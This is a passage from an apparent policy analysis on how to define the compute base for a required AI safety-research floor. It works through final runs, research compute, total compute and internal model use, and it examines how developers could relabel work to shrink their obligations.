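All three shares also measure spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If their utilization were twice that of other R&D, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

None of these problems is large enough to make final runs the majority of R&D at any of the three companies. The exact shares are much less reliable than that conclusion, and none covers 2026. The example developer's 80 units are 17% of its 480 units of final runs, experiments and safety research, which is between the estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax.

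The share can also fall while research grows. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI expected later models to need larger runs again. But a floor based on final-run compute could have required less safety work from OpenAI in a year when its R&D compute spending nearly doubled.

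### How a developer can shrink its final runs

A developer can shrink the base by calling the early part of a run an experiment. It can choose the label afterwards, because a run is final only if the developer releases or uses the model. Suppose the example developer trains a model for 50 units, records that as exploratory research, and then continues from the saved model for another 30. If only the last 30 units count, a 10% floor requires 3 units of safety work instead of 8.

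The Commission's guidelines prevent this move. When a developer builds existing weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into a new model, it has to count the compute that produced them. But the guidelines leave out the trial runs the developer used to choose data and settings, because those runs contributed only knowledge. That reason also applies poorly when an agent reads the results and adjusts the next run, since no human has learned what the results showed.

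A developer can keep compute out of the count by splitting a run if the rule ignores small pieces of training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested that US regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning began to improve performance measurably at about that level. For an original run of 60 units, the limit would be 9 units, so a developer could do two rounds of 8 units each and count neither unless the rule added them together. California and New York count "any subsequent fine-tuning", which suits a floor better. A developer can also train several models separately and merge their weights, and the Commission then counts the training of all of them.

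Distillation allows a bigger reduction. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, then train a smaller "student" on the teacher's output and release only the student. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth. Epoch AI cites the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in such ways can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten.

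If the example developer uses 70 units to train a teacher and 10 to train a student, the Commission's method counts only the student's 10, and a 10% floor requires one unit of safety work. A drafter can prevent this by specifying that a model used to produce training data counts as put to use. The teacher's training is then a final run even if no customer sees the model.

### Reinforcement learning and the line between training and inference

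Reinforcement learning makes the boundary of a training run harder to draw, because much of the work is running the model. In each step, the model makes several attempts at each task in a set, a checking program or a reward model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then generates the next round of attempts.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each training step. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating attempts can take 70% of the computing resources when a model may write up to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt.

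A developer could therefore record most of its reinforcement learning compute as inference. If 40 of the example developer's 80 units go to reinforcement learning and 70% of that is generation, it could record 28 units as inference and reduce the base to 52.

How much it could move depends on the unit. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the operations into three parts:

*F*(total) = *F*(generation) + *F*(update) + *F*(scoring).

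Generation's share of the compute depends on how many of the generated tokens the developer trains on. By the usual approximation, generating a token takes 2 operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and updating the model on one takes 6. If a simple program does the scoring with negligible compute and the developer trains on every token, generation takes 2/8, or 25%, of the operations. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the tokens, updating takes an average of 1.5 operations per parameter for each token generated, and generation's share is 2/3.5, or 57%.

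Generation takes a larger share of chip-hours than of operations because it uses chips less efficiently. According to *SortedRL*, chips spend much of their time during generation loading the model from memory. If generation is 25% of the operations and its utilization is a third of that of updating, it takes half the chip-hours. Treating generation as inference therefore removes more of the base under a rule that counts chip-hours than under one that counts operations.

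Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate attempts with the same software they use to serve customers, but say this "is not ordinary serving". The attempts become training data, and the developer has to send updated weights back to the machines that produce them. An auditor can look for both signs. If a job's output goes to a training process, the job is training, whatever software it uses. The definition should also cover the attempts a developer discards, the scoring, and the time chips spend waiting for the slowest attempts to finish.

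Some jobs serve a customer and train a model at once. If a developer generates eight answers to a customer's question, shows the customer one and trains on all eight, at most an eighth of the generation compute is customer inference. The rest is research, even though customer-facing servers generated all eight answers.

A developer can also move compute from training to inference without relabelling anything. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model can do about as well with a hundredth of the training compute if it uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute. If a developer trains less and lets its model work longer on each customer's question, its training compute falls, and a floor based on training or research compute would not count the extra inference.

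### All research compute

A drafter can make most of these labels irrelevant by using all research compute as the base. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to build, change, test or study models, or to improve the methods for making them, whether or not it releases the results. It includes failed runs, unreleased models, teacher models, reward models, synthetic data and safety research. It also includes running agents to do research, but separating that from other internal use needs its own rules. The calculations below therefore leave out the developer's 120 units of internal use and use a base of 480 units.

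With this base, the developer gains nothing by labeling 50 units of a final run as an experiment, because the total is 480 units either way. The drafter also doesn't have to decide whether a small model's training compute should include the training of the larger model that generated its data, a question Epoch AI raises about thresholds. For a floor, the larger model's training counts once, in the year it happens, however many smaller models learn from it.

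When a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one, its base includes the larger model's training compute only if the developer trained that model itself. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's base would not include the compute that Anthropic used to train Claude. A developer's base would also omit the compute used by any outside firm that does part of its research.

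### Where research compute ends

If the base is research compute, the drafter must also decide how to treat product engineering, which uses compute to make finished models faster, cheaper or better suited to a particular product. Some of this work, such as testing whether servers can handle heavy traffic, doesn't change the model. But a developer that sells a coding assistant could describe months of training on programming tasks as product engineering. The drafter can rely less on such descriptions by asking whether the work changes a model's weights or tests possible changes to them. The drawback is that this test also counts distillation done only to make a model cheaper to serve. It would also need an exemption for fine-tuning that a customer orders for its own use.

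Evaluation is another borderline case. The Commission excludes it as purely diagnostic, which is reasonable for tests of a finished model, but during development, test results determine what researchers try next. If the base excluded evaluations, a developer comparing ten training methods could train ten small models and record most of the project as evaluation. It is safer to include all evaluations in the base and also count those that test for dangerous behavior as safety work.

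Data generation is easy to hide because a developer can run it on the same servers that answer customers and record it as customer inference. It can also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, although it calls this a relatively extreme case. A developer could also use the Commission's exclusion for public data by publishing a dataset it had generated and dropping the compute from its total. The exclusion exists because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exclude data a developer collects from the web, but a developer knows which data it generated itself.

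Safety work that also improves capability is harder to deal with, because the rule has to separate the work that counts as safety from everything else in the base. Training a model on human preferences can make it refuse dangerous requests and also make it a better product. Pistillo and Villalobos list both aligning models with human preferences and drawing out their capabilities among the usual purposes of fine-tuning. A rule could count only the work that a developer would not have done for commercial reasons, but an auditor can't observe what the developer would have done otherwise. Counting a fixed fraction of preference training, such as half, would be crude but much easier to audit.

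Suppose the example developer faces a 10% floor on its 480 units. It first records 60 units of data generation as customer inference. Then it counts 12 units of preference training as safety research, though it had recorded them as experiments.

| | Base | Reported safety work | Required at 10% | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 480 | 30 | 48 | 6.25% |
| After moving 60 units of data generation | 420 | 30 | 42 | 7.1% |
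| After also relabelling 12 units of preference training | 420 | 42 | 42 | 10% |

The developer now meets the floor by relabelling 72 units, or 15% of its research compute, without changing any of its work. With accurate records, it would have had to reassign 18 units of experiments to safety research.

A base of research compute is still much harder to shrink than a base of final runs. Moving 60 units out of the 480-unit research base lowers the requirement by an eighth. If the base were only the 80 units of final runs, moving 60 of them into experiments would lower the requirement by three quarters, and the developer could do that without involving customer service.

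### The case for and against research compute

Much of the progress in AI comes from better methods, which developers find through experiments. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, are fairly strong evidence of this. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%, although the added training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer. Epoch AI also points out that scaling up such training takes a lot of testing and experimentation. That work would raise a floor based on research compute but hardly affect one based on final runs.

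Research compute still tracks capability only loosely. A company behind the leaders can copy methods that others discovered, so it may build a similar model with fewer experiments and be required to do less safety work. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it, since its share of compute for final training runs is relatively high, but Z.ai does not. They consider three companies with wide error margins too few to settle the question. If the pattern is real, a research-compute base would put more of the burden on frontier developers, which is acceptable if new dangers are most likely to appear there first.

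A base of training and experiment compute also excludes customer inference, so a company can serve more customers without raising its safety requirement. A drafter who thinks wide use of a model creates its own risks will see this as a defect, but it suits a floor aimed at the risks of developing more capable models.

The main argument against research compute is that what counts toward it depends on how the developer labels its own work. Epoch AI could estimate the compute for final training runs from outside, using satellite images of a data center for GPT-4.5 and published details for many other models. For total R&D compute, it needed the companies' own figures, which for OpenAI came from leaked investor documents. California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions that must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and research compute would do badly by that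 standard.

In their prospectuses, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai both reported R&D compute separately from the compute that served their customers, which suggests that companies can separate the two when they have to. But Z.ai's figure left out hardware the company owned, and a prospectus doesn't show whether a job that generated training data on a server used for customers was classified correctly.

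A drafter can reduce the developer's discretion by counting all compute as research unless the developer can show from its records that the compute served a customer or had another exempt purpose. The example developer would then have to match its 60 units of data generation to actual customer requests before excluding them from the base.

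## Using all compute, including customer service, as the base

A base of research compute is only as reliable as the developer's records of which jobs were research. A drafter can avoid most of the work of classifying jobs by using total compute, which counts every chip-hour the developer uses, whether for training models or serving customers. The example developer uses 1,000 units in total, including 400 to serve customers.

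The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is the most detailed current proposal for rules on total compute. It proposes that the US government require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The paper calls its proposals tentative and gives both percentages as examples.

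The aim is to slow capability research while letting companies keep earning money. Either a customer minimum or a high enough safety minimum could do that alone, but the AI Futures Project combines them so that safety research gets some of the freed compute. It models the minimums as starting once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Before then, it wants the government and companies to run a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5–20%, partly to work out the publication rules.

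The pilot would require the example developer to do 50 to 200 units of safety research, up from the 30 it does now. The full minimums would change its work much more.

| Use of compute | Now | Under the 70% and 25% minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 400 | 700 |
| Safety research | 30 | 250 |
| Final training runs, experiments and internal use | 570 | 50 |

Internal use is in the last row because the proposal has no separate share for it.

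The developer can reach 700 units of customer inference only if customers want that much. If they want no more than 400, and the base excludes idle chips, the developer can use only 571 units, because 400 is 70% of 571. It would then have 143 units for safety research and 29 for capability work, and 429 units would sit idle.

Percentages also let capability work grow with total compute. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% is back to its original amount of capability compute after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the extra time from a constant percentage comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research, so it wants the government to measure models' capabilities and adjust the minimums.

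### Enforcing publication instead of judging research

To enforce a safety minimum, a regulator would normally have to decide which projects are safety research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because developers know far more than regulators about their own projects and most research probably mixes safety with capability. It would instead have auditors check that the developer publishes the code and results from the compute it counts toward the minimum. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the research but share the benefit with all its competitors.

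This should discourage most disguised capability research, but it works less well for findings that competitors can't easily use. The best mix of training data for one company's model may be of little use to another company. A developer can also use a result exclusively until it publishes, so the rule needs a deadline. Publication also doesn't prevent pointless work. A developer that wanted to meet the minimum with very few researchers could run large, uninformative experiments and publish them all, and an auditor who checked only for publication would have to accept them.

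The AI Futures Project worries most that openness will make safety research less useful. Safety researchers ideally study the models and code that a developer uses, but a developer may keep its production code out of experiments it has to publish. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, which it considers low enough to be tolerable even if developers effectively used it all for capabilities. Developers would publish all results and all code, except for categories of code that auditors or regulators had approved for redaction in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors for more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance became public. Once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise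 the minimum to about 25%.

Even then, the group expects safety research to advance capability somewhat. It did not measure this effect, but its modeling assumes that putting 25% of compute into safety research advances capability as much as putting another 5% into capability research. For the example developer, 250 units of safety research would have the same effect as adding 50 units of capability research to the 50 the rule allows.

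The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with its own proposal. The developer would keep the research private, and auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability findings in its own models. Keeping the research private would let researchers work with production code. But the auditors would have to make the judgments that the publication rule avoids, and also put a value on the findings.

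### Research disguised as customer service

If a floor only requires a share of total compute for safety, a developer gains nothing by disguising research as customer service, because both count toward the total. Adding a customer minimum gives the developer a reason to disguise research. Under the 70% customer minimum and 25% safety minimum, the example developer must add 20 units of total compute to gain one for capability work, because 14 must go to customers and 5 to safety. It can gain the same unit without buying any chips if it disguises a unit of research as customer inference.

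The AI Futures Project names two ways to do this. An outside firm could use the developer's model to generate training data, or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, and send the best output back to the developer. Because the firm is a customer, the developer could record that compute as customer inference. The developer could also train on its own logs of customer requests and the model's answers.

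If even a small share of customer inference is disguised capability work, a developer can do much more capability work than it reports. Suppose an outside firm used 50 of the example developer's 700 units of customer inference to generate training data for the developer. The developer would then be using 100 units for capability work instead of 50, but it would still report exactly 70%, 25% and 5%. The arrangement need not cost much. If the firm paid $10 million for access to the model and sold the data back for $11 million, the developer would lose $1 million plus the cost of running the chips.

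To prevent such sales, the group would have developers agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside. But the firm could give the data away in return for cheap access to the model, or run experiments with the developer's agents and sell the conclusions or code, which are arguably not data. Two developers could also buy access to each other's models and generate their own training data, each counting the other as a customer. A drafter should therefore ban obtaining AI-generated data from outside by any means, including by running another company's model. Even an honest developer would find this ban hard to follow, because it can't easily tell how much of the text or code it buys from human contractors was AI-generated.

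The group also wants developers to agree not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. Developers could still learn from this data in other ways. Researchers could read the logs to find where the model fails and write new training tasks to fix it, and agents could do the same on a much larger scale. The developer could also test two versions of a model on live customers and keep the better one. As worded, the ban would also hurt safety, because it would stop a developer from training a misuse filter on real attempts at misuse.

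Neither ban covers data that a developer generates before the rule takes effect. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for a stricter version of its proposal, in which a 100% customer minimum would temporarily stop all capability research.

The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify the customer share if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post objected that the only existing example is the access Anthropic gives the evaluator METR, which is voluntary and which Anthropic could withdraw. One also argued that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The group believes the government could require a slowdown today but accepts that some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress.

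### Whether customers or research should give up the compute

A safety floor on total compute sets how much safety research a developer must do, but lets the developer choose what to give up for it. Under a 10% floor, the example developer would need 70 more units for safety research. It could take them from serving customers and keep capability research at full speed, or take them from capability research and serve customers as before.

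Gan models this choice for a single developer during a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and at that split the period lasts 18 months. A regulator tries to minimize the chance that people lose control of AI. In the main results, it can't take away more than 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the period or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

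If the extra compute for safety research comes from customer service, safety research progresses faster and capabilities still advance on schedule, but customers get less service. If the shares stay constant over time, safety research can rise from 5% to 14.8% of compute before reaching the limit on lost services, leaving customers with 35.2%.

If the compute comes from capability research, new models arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time before each advance, but the world is also exposed to the dangers of each generation of models for longer. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free when the period ends.

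Starting from the 14.8% allocation, Gan finds that taking a little more compute from research reduces the accumulated danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. But customers also lose about 68% more in services, so taking compute from them sacrifices less service for the same reduction in danger. This assumes that customers can use all the compute that research eventually frees. If they can't use any of it, finishing sooner is worth much less to them, and taking compute from research becomes the better option. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

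The answer also depends on how much compute research has at the start. In the model, halving research compute slows progress by about 30%, and the slowdown depends on the proportion of its compute that research loses. Taking one percentage point removes a fiftieth of a 50% research share, which delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. The same point is a sixty-fifth of a 65% share, and taking it causes a delay of 0.09 months. A developer with a larger research share also has less compute serving customers, so each further point it takes from them hurts them more. If the research share is above about 64%, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything research frees. This threshold's similarity to the 63.5% figure is a coincidence. Below 42%, taking compute from customers does less harm, even if they could use nothing that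 research frees.

The example developer uses 45% of its compute for final training runs and experiments, or 57% if internal use is included. Both figures are between 42% and 64%, so under Gan's other assumptions, the right source depends on how much more compute the developer's customers could use.

The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower that chance to 40%. On these assumptions, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers it to 57.7%. For the same loss of services, the developer can lower it to 51.0% by starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cutting that share in steps. The share returns to 5% when AI is halfway to its final capability, at about month 15 of the 18. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead,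 front-loading lowers it to 13.8%.

The choice between customers and research is less sensitive to some of these assumptions. The starting probability does not affect it, and the break-even point stays between 61.8% and 65.3% under different assumptions about how danger builds up. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, customers are the better source of compute even if customers can't use any of the freed compute. The value customers place on additional service matters even more, and Gan chose that value instead of estimating it.

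Gan also tests what happens if safety research advances capability at the same one-to-five ratio that the AI Futures Project assumes. A regulator that must choose constant shares without knowing about this effect can end up with a catastrophe risk 5.9 percentage points higher than it could have achieved. In the cases without the effect, uncertainty about safety research adds at most 0.15 points to the risk under the same limit on lost services. These figures also rely on assumed risks, but they are a reason for a regulator to find out how much safety research advances capability, even if the regulator enforces publication and never has to classify a project.

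### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company offered shares to the public, includes its accounts. Gan calculates from them that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% in the first half of 2026 therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Because this is above 64%, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

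That conclusion is plausible but far from certain. If free users and internal use took 10 points of the 73%, capability research would be below 64%. The 73% also includes some safety research. The shares measure spending rather than chip-hours, and they can change a lot in a year. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. Both shares are below the point where the answer changes.

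Gan also infers that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. The evidence is that Anthropic reports more demand than it could serve and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". A chip shortage could explain the unmet demand just as well. But if Gan is right, Anthropic would probably meet a safety floor by serving fewer customers, the opposite of what Gan recommends. A customer minimum like the AI Futures Project's would prevent that.

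A total-compute base fits the way Anthropic manages its compute. According to Gan, the company plans and assesses its "single, fungible pool" of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic built its own software to assign workloads to different chips across several cloud providers. The company already has a total, but it would probably need new accounting to report a narrower base. Even its estimate that safety took about 6% of research compute relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

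The total is also public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. A 5% floor on that spending would have risen from $117 million to $447 million. A safety program probably couldn't make good use of almost four times as much money within a year, because it would also need more researchers.

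A total in dollars can also grow because compute costs more. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion went to compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the multi-year price, the whole quarter's expense would have been about $7.4 billion at multi-year prices. A percentage floor on actual spending would then require about a third more safety spending than the same floor calculated at multi-year prices.

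### Customer growth and research-only developers

A developer can't shrink a total-compute base by moving work between internal categories, which is the main advantage of this base. Under a research base, the example developer could lower its obligation by recording 60 units of data generation as customer inference, but its total compute is 1,000 units either way. The developer could still relabel other work as safety research or move work out of the company, for instance by having a cloud partner serve its models.

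The disadvantage is that a developer must do more safety research when its ordinary customer service grows. The next table shows the example developer with different numbers of customers under a 5% floor. In every row, the developer uses the same 600 units for research and internal use, including 30 for safety research.

| Customer inference | All compute | Safety research required at 5% | Shortfall |
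|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 800 | 1,400 | 70 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 2,200 | 110 | 80 |

A developer with no customers meets the floor exactly. If it also used 1,600 units of compute for customer inference, it would have to do nearly four times as much safety research, although its models would be no more capable. That increase is hard to justify if most of the danger comes from developing more capable models. A company that kept its strongest models to itself would have a smaller safety requirement than one that did the same research and sold access to the resulting models.

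Two reasonable arguments support including the compute that serves customers anyway. First, wide use of a model may itself be dangerous, because more people can misuse it. Second, a developer can switch this compute to research. The example developer could move its 400 units to experiments next month, and a base of total compute already includes them.

A low floor would probably add little to the cost of serving customers. If a developer buys new compute for its safety research, a 5% floor adds about 5 cents of safety spending to each dollar of customer compute. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, and at most $2.4 billion of its compute spending was for paying customers. Each dollar of that compute therefore brought in at least $6.70, though this figure may be too high if cloud partners bore some of the cost of serving its models. Five cents is less than 1%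 of $6.70. A 25% floor would add 33 cents, or about 5%. The cost could be higher when chips are scarce, because new safety research would then displace work that customers want.

A drafter could compromise by counting only part of customer inference. Suppose the floor is *r* and each unit of customer inference counts as *w* units in the base, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Each unit of real customer service then raises the obligation by *rw*, while each unit of research disguised as customer service lowers it by *r*(1 − *w*). These two amounts add up to *r*, so the drafter can reduce one only by increasing the other. Under a 5% floor with *w* at one half, both are 0.025 units. A low weight suits a regulator that can check which jobs really served customers, but without that check a full weight is more suitable.

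## Counting internal use of models

A rule that covers training, experiments and customer inference can still leave out the compute a developer uses to run models for its own work. The example developer uses 120 units a year this way. A base of total compute includes this use automatically, but a narrower definition has to list it explicitly, because an agent that spends a day debugging training code is neither training a model nor serving a customer.

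OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. Since January 2026 the agents have also done much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output. Developers also run models to generate training data, evaluate other models, monitor agents for dangerous behavior, do office work and test products. Some models may only ever be used internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release.

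A base that omits internal use becomes less accurate as agents take over research. Suppose the example developer moves 60 units from experiments to research agents, because the agents choose experiments well enough that the developer needs fewer. Its research may speed up, but the base of final training runs, experiments and safety research falls from 480 units to 420. A 10% floor then requires 42 units of safety research instead of 48.

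Agents can also make experiments more valuable, which would limit the damage. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where labor includes agents. Doubling labor alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, while doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a developer whose researchers get more done therefore has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. If it does, a base that counts only experiments and training will grow along with the agents. But a developer that is short of chips may have to take the agents' compute from its experiments.

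### How much compute internal use takes

In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed that developers track how they divide compute among several training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Separating internal from external inference helps distinguish automation from ordinary growth. The example developer's ratio of internal use to customer inference is 120 to 400, or 0.3. If both double, the ratio stays the same, but if only internal use doubles, it rises to 0.6.

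The ratio also depends on how much customers use the models. If the developer lost a quarter of its customer inference, the ratio would rise to 0.4 without any more automation. Chan and colleagues add that more efficient models can reduce the compute an activity needs, and that companies may classify the same work differently. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts evaluations and reinforcement learning attempts as internal inference, while the example developer records them as experiments or training. Under the paper's definition, the developer's internal use would be well above 120 units. This difference in classification would not affect a floor whose base included all of these activities and counted each chip-hour once.

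Chan and colleagues consider these figures highly sensitive because they could reveal a developer's resources and how productively it uses them. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Developers do guard such information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

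Anthropic has been more open about percentages. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026, twice the share for safety work. EconoTimes' account does not make clear whether the 12% covers only running the agents or also the experiments they launched, which could use far more compute.

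By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure comes from classifying about 15,000 tasks, not from measuring compute, and a task that takes an engineer all week may need very little compute.

OpenAI reported its researchers' use of agents in dollars. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to run the models from their own software. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a small group probably accounts for most of the total. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

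These prices overstate the compute involved. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, took in about $6.70 for each dollar of customer compute, $600 of use would represent about $90 of compute. The growth rate is stronger evidence than the dollar amount. Still, usage can't keep doubling every month for long, because after a year it would be about 4,000 times as high.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. The estimate is based partly on chip sales, so it doesn't show how much of the capacity developers used internally. But it does affect the choice of unit, because a base that converts new chips to old ones by their rated operations could grow 2.6-fold while the chips' capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold.

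The evidence on how much internal use contributes is also incomplete. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. Tadepalli gives METR's estimate of AI's share as 80%, but argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra R&D compute that AI help encourages. Either estimate would make internal use too important to leave out of a floor meant to track the pace of research.

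### Three definitions and ten jobs

A drafter could count all internal use, meaning every chip-hour spent running a model for the developer's own purposes. A narrower definition would count only research use, where the model helps build, change, test or study AI models. A third option is to count any job, research or not, that uses a model above a stated capability.

The table sorts the example developer's 120 units under each definition. It leaves out data generation and evaluations, which the developer already records as experiments, and agents doing safety research, which the developer includes in its 30 units of safety research.

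| Job | Units | All internal use | Research use only | Models above a stated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent running training experiments | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent repairing research infrastructure | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small model summarizing papers for researchers | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety monitor watching the first two agents | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misuse filter on customer conversations | 8 | Yes | No | No |
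| Coding agent working on the customer app | 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent testing the company's own security | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff chatbot for office work | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Staff trial of a new product feature | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Unreleased model on trial with selected customers | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total counted | 120 | 120 | 80 | 87 |
| Base, including the other 480 units | | 600 | 560 | 567 |
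| Safety research required at 10% | | 60 | 56 | 56.7 |

The customer trial could easily fall outside every category. A definition of internal use limited to the developer's staff and systems would exclude it because its users are outside the company, but it isn't ordinary customer inference because the model isn't finished. The drafter can avoid this gap by treating all use before general release as internal. In the table, the trial also counts as research because the developer uses the results to decide what to change. The safety monitor counts as research because the agents it watches are doing research.

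For this developer, the choice among the definitions changes the requirement by at most 4 units, while excluding internal use lowers it by 12. Excluding internal use makes a larger difference if the two research agents and their monitor grow fivefold. The requirement then rises to 86.4 units if all internal use counts, 82.4 if only research use counts and 78.7 under the capability test, but stays at 48 if the rule excludes internal use.

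A good argument for a capability test is that it would cover frontier models from their first day of internal use, while leaving out a weak chatbot that drafts emails. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that developers use frontier models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public couldn't use. Rules that apply only on public deployment miss those risks.

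Choosing the test is difficult. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress, but much further ahead on a test of how well it can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give it many general skills because it was meant for internal use. A floor that relied on the general index could therefore miss a model built specifically for research.

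Developers can also switch to models just below the limit. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model after finding early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that the total fell by about 2%. This example involves training rather than office or agent use, and the restrictions concerned security rather than a floor. But a base that counted only Astra-class models would have shrunk by more than half while OpenAI did nearly as much reinforcement learning as before.

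Counting only research use avoids the capability test but requires the auditor to judge the purpose of each job, and the same coding agent can work on both the customer app and training code. Counting all internal use is the better default because it avoids that judgment, and including the staff chatbot raises the example developer's safety research requirement by only half a unit under a 10% floor. If office use grows much larger, the drafter could exempt it where the developer can show that the models had no access to research code or systems.

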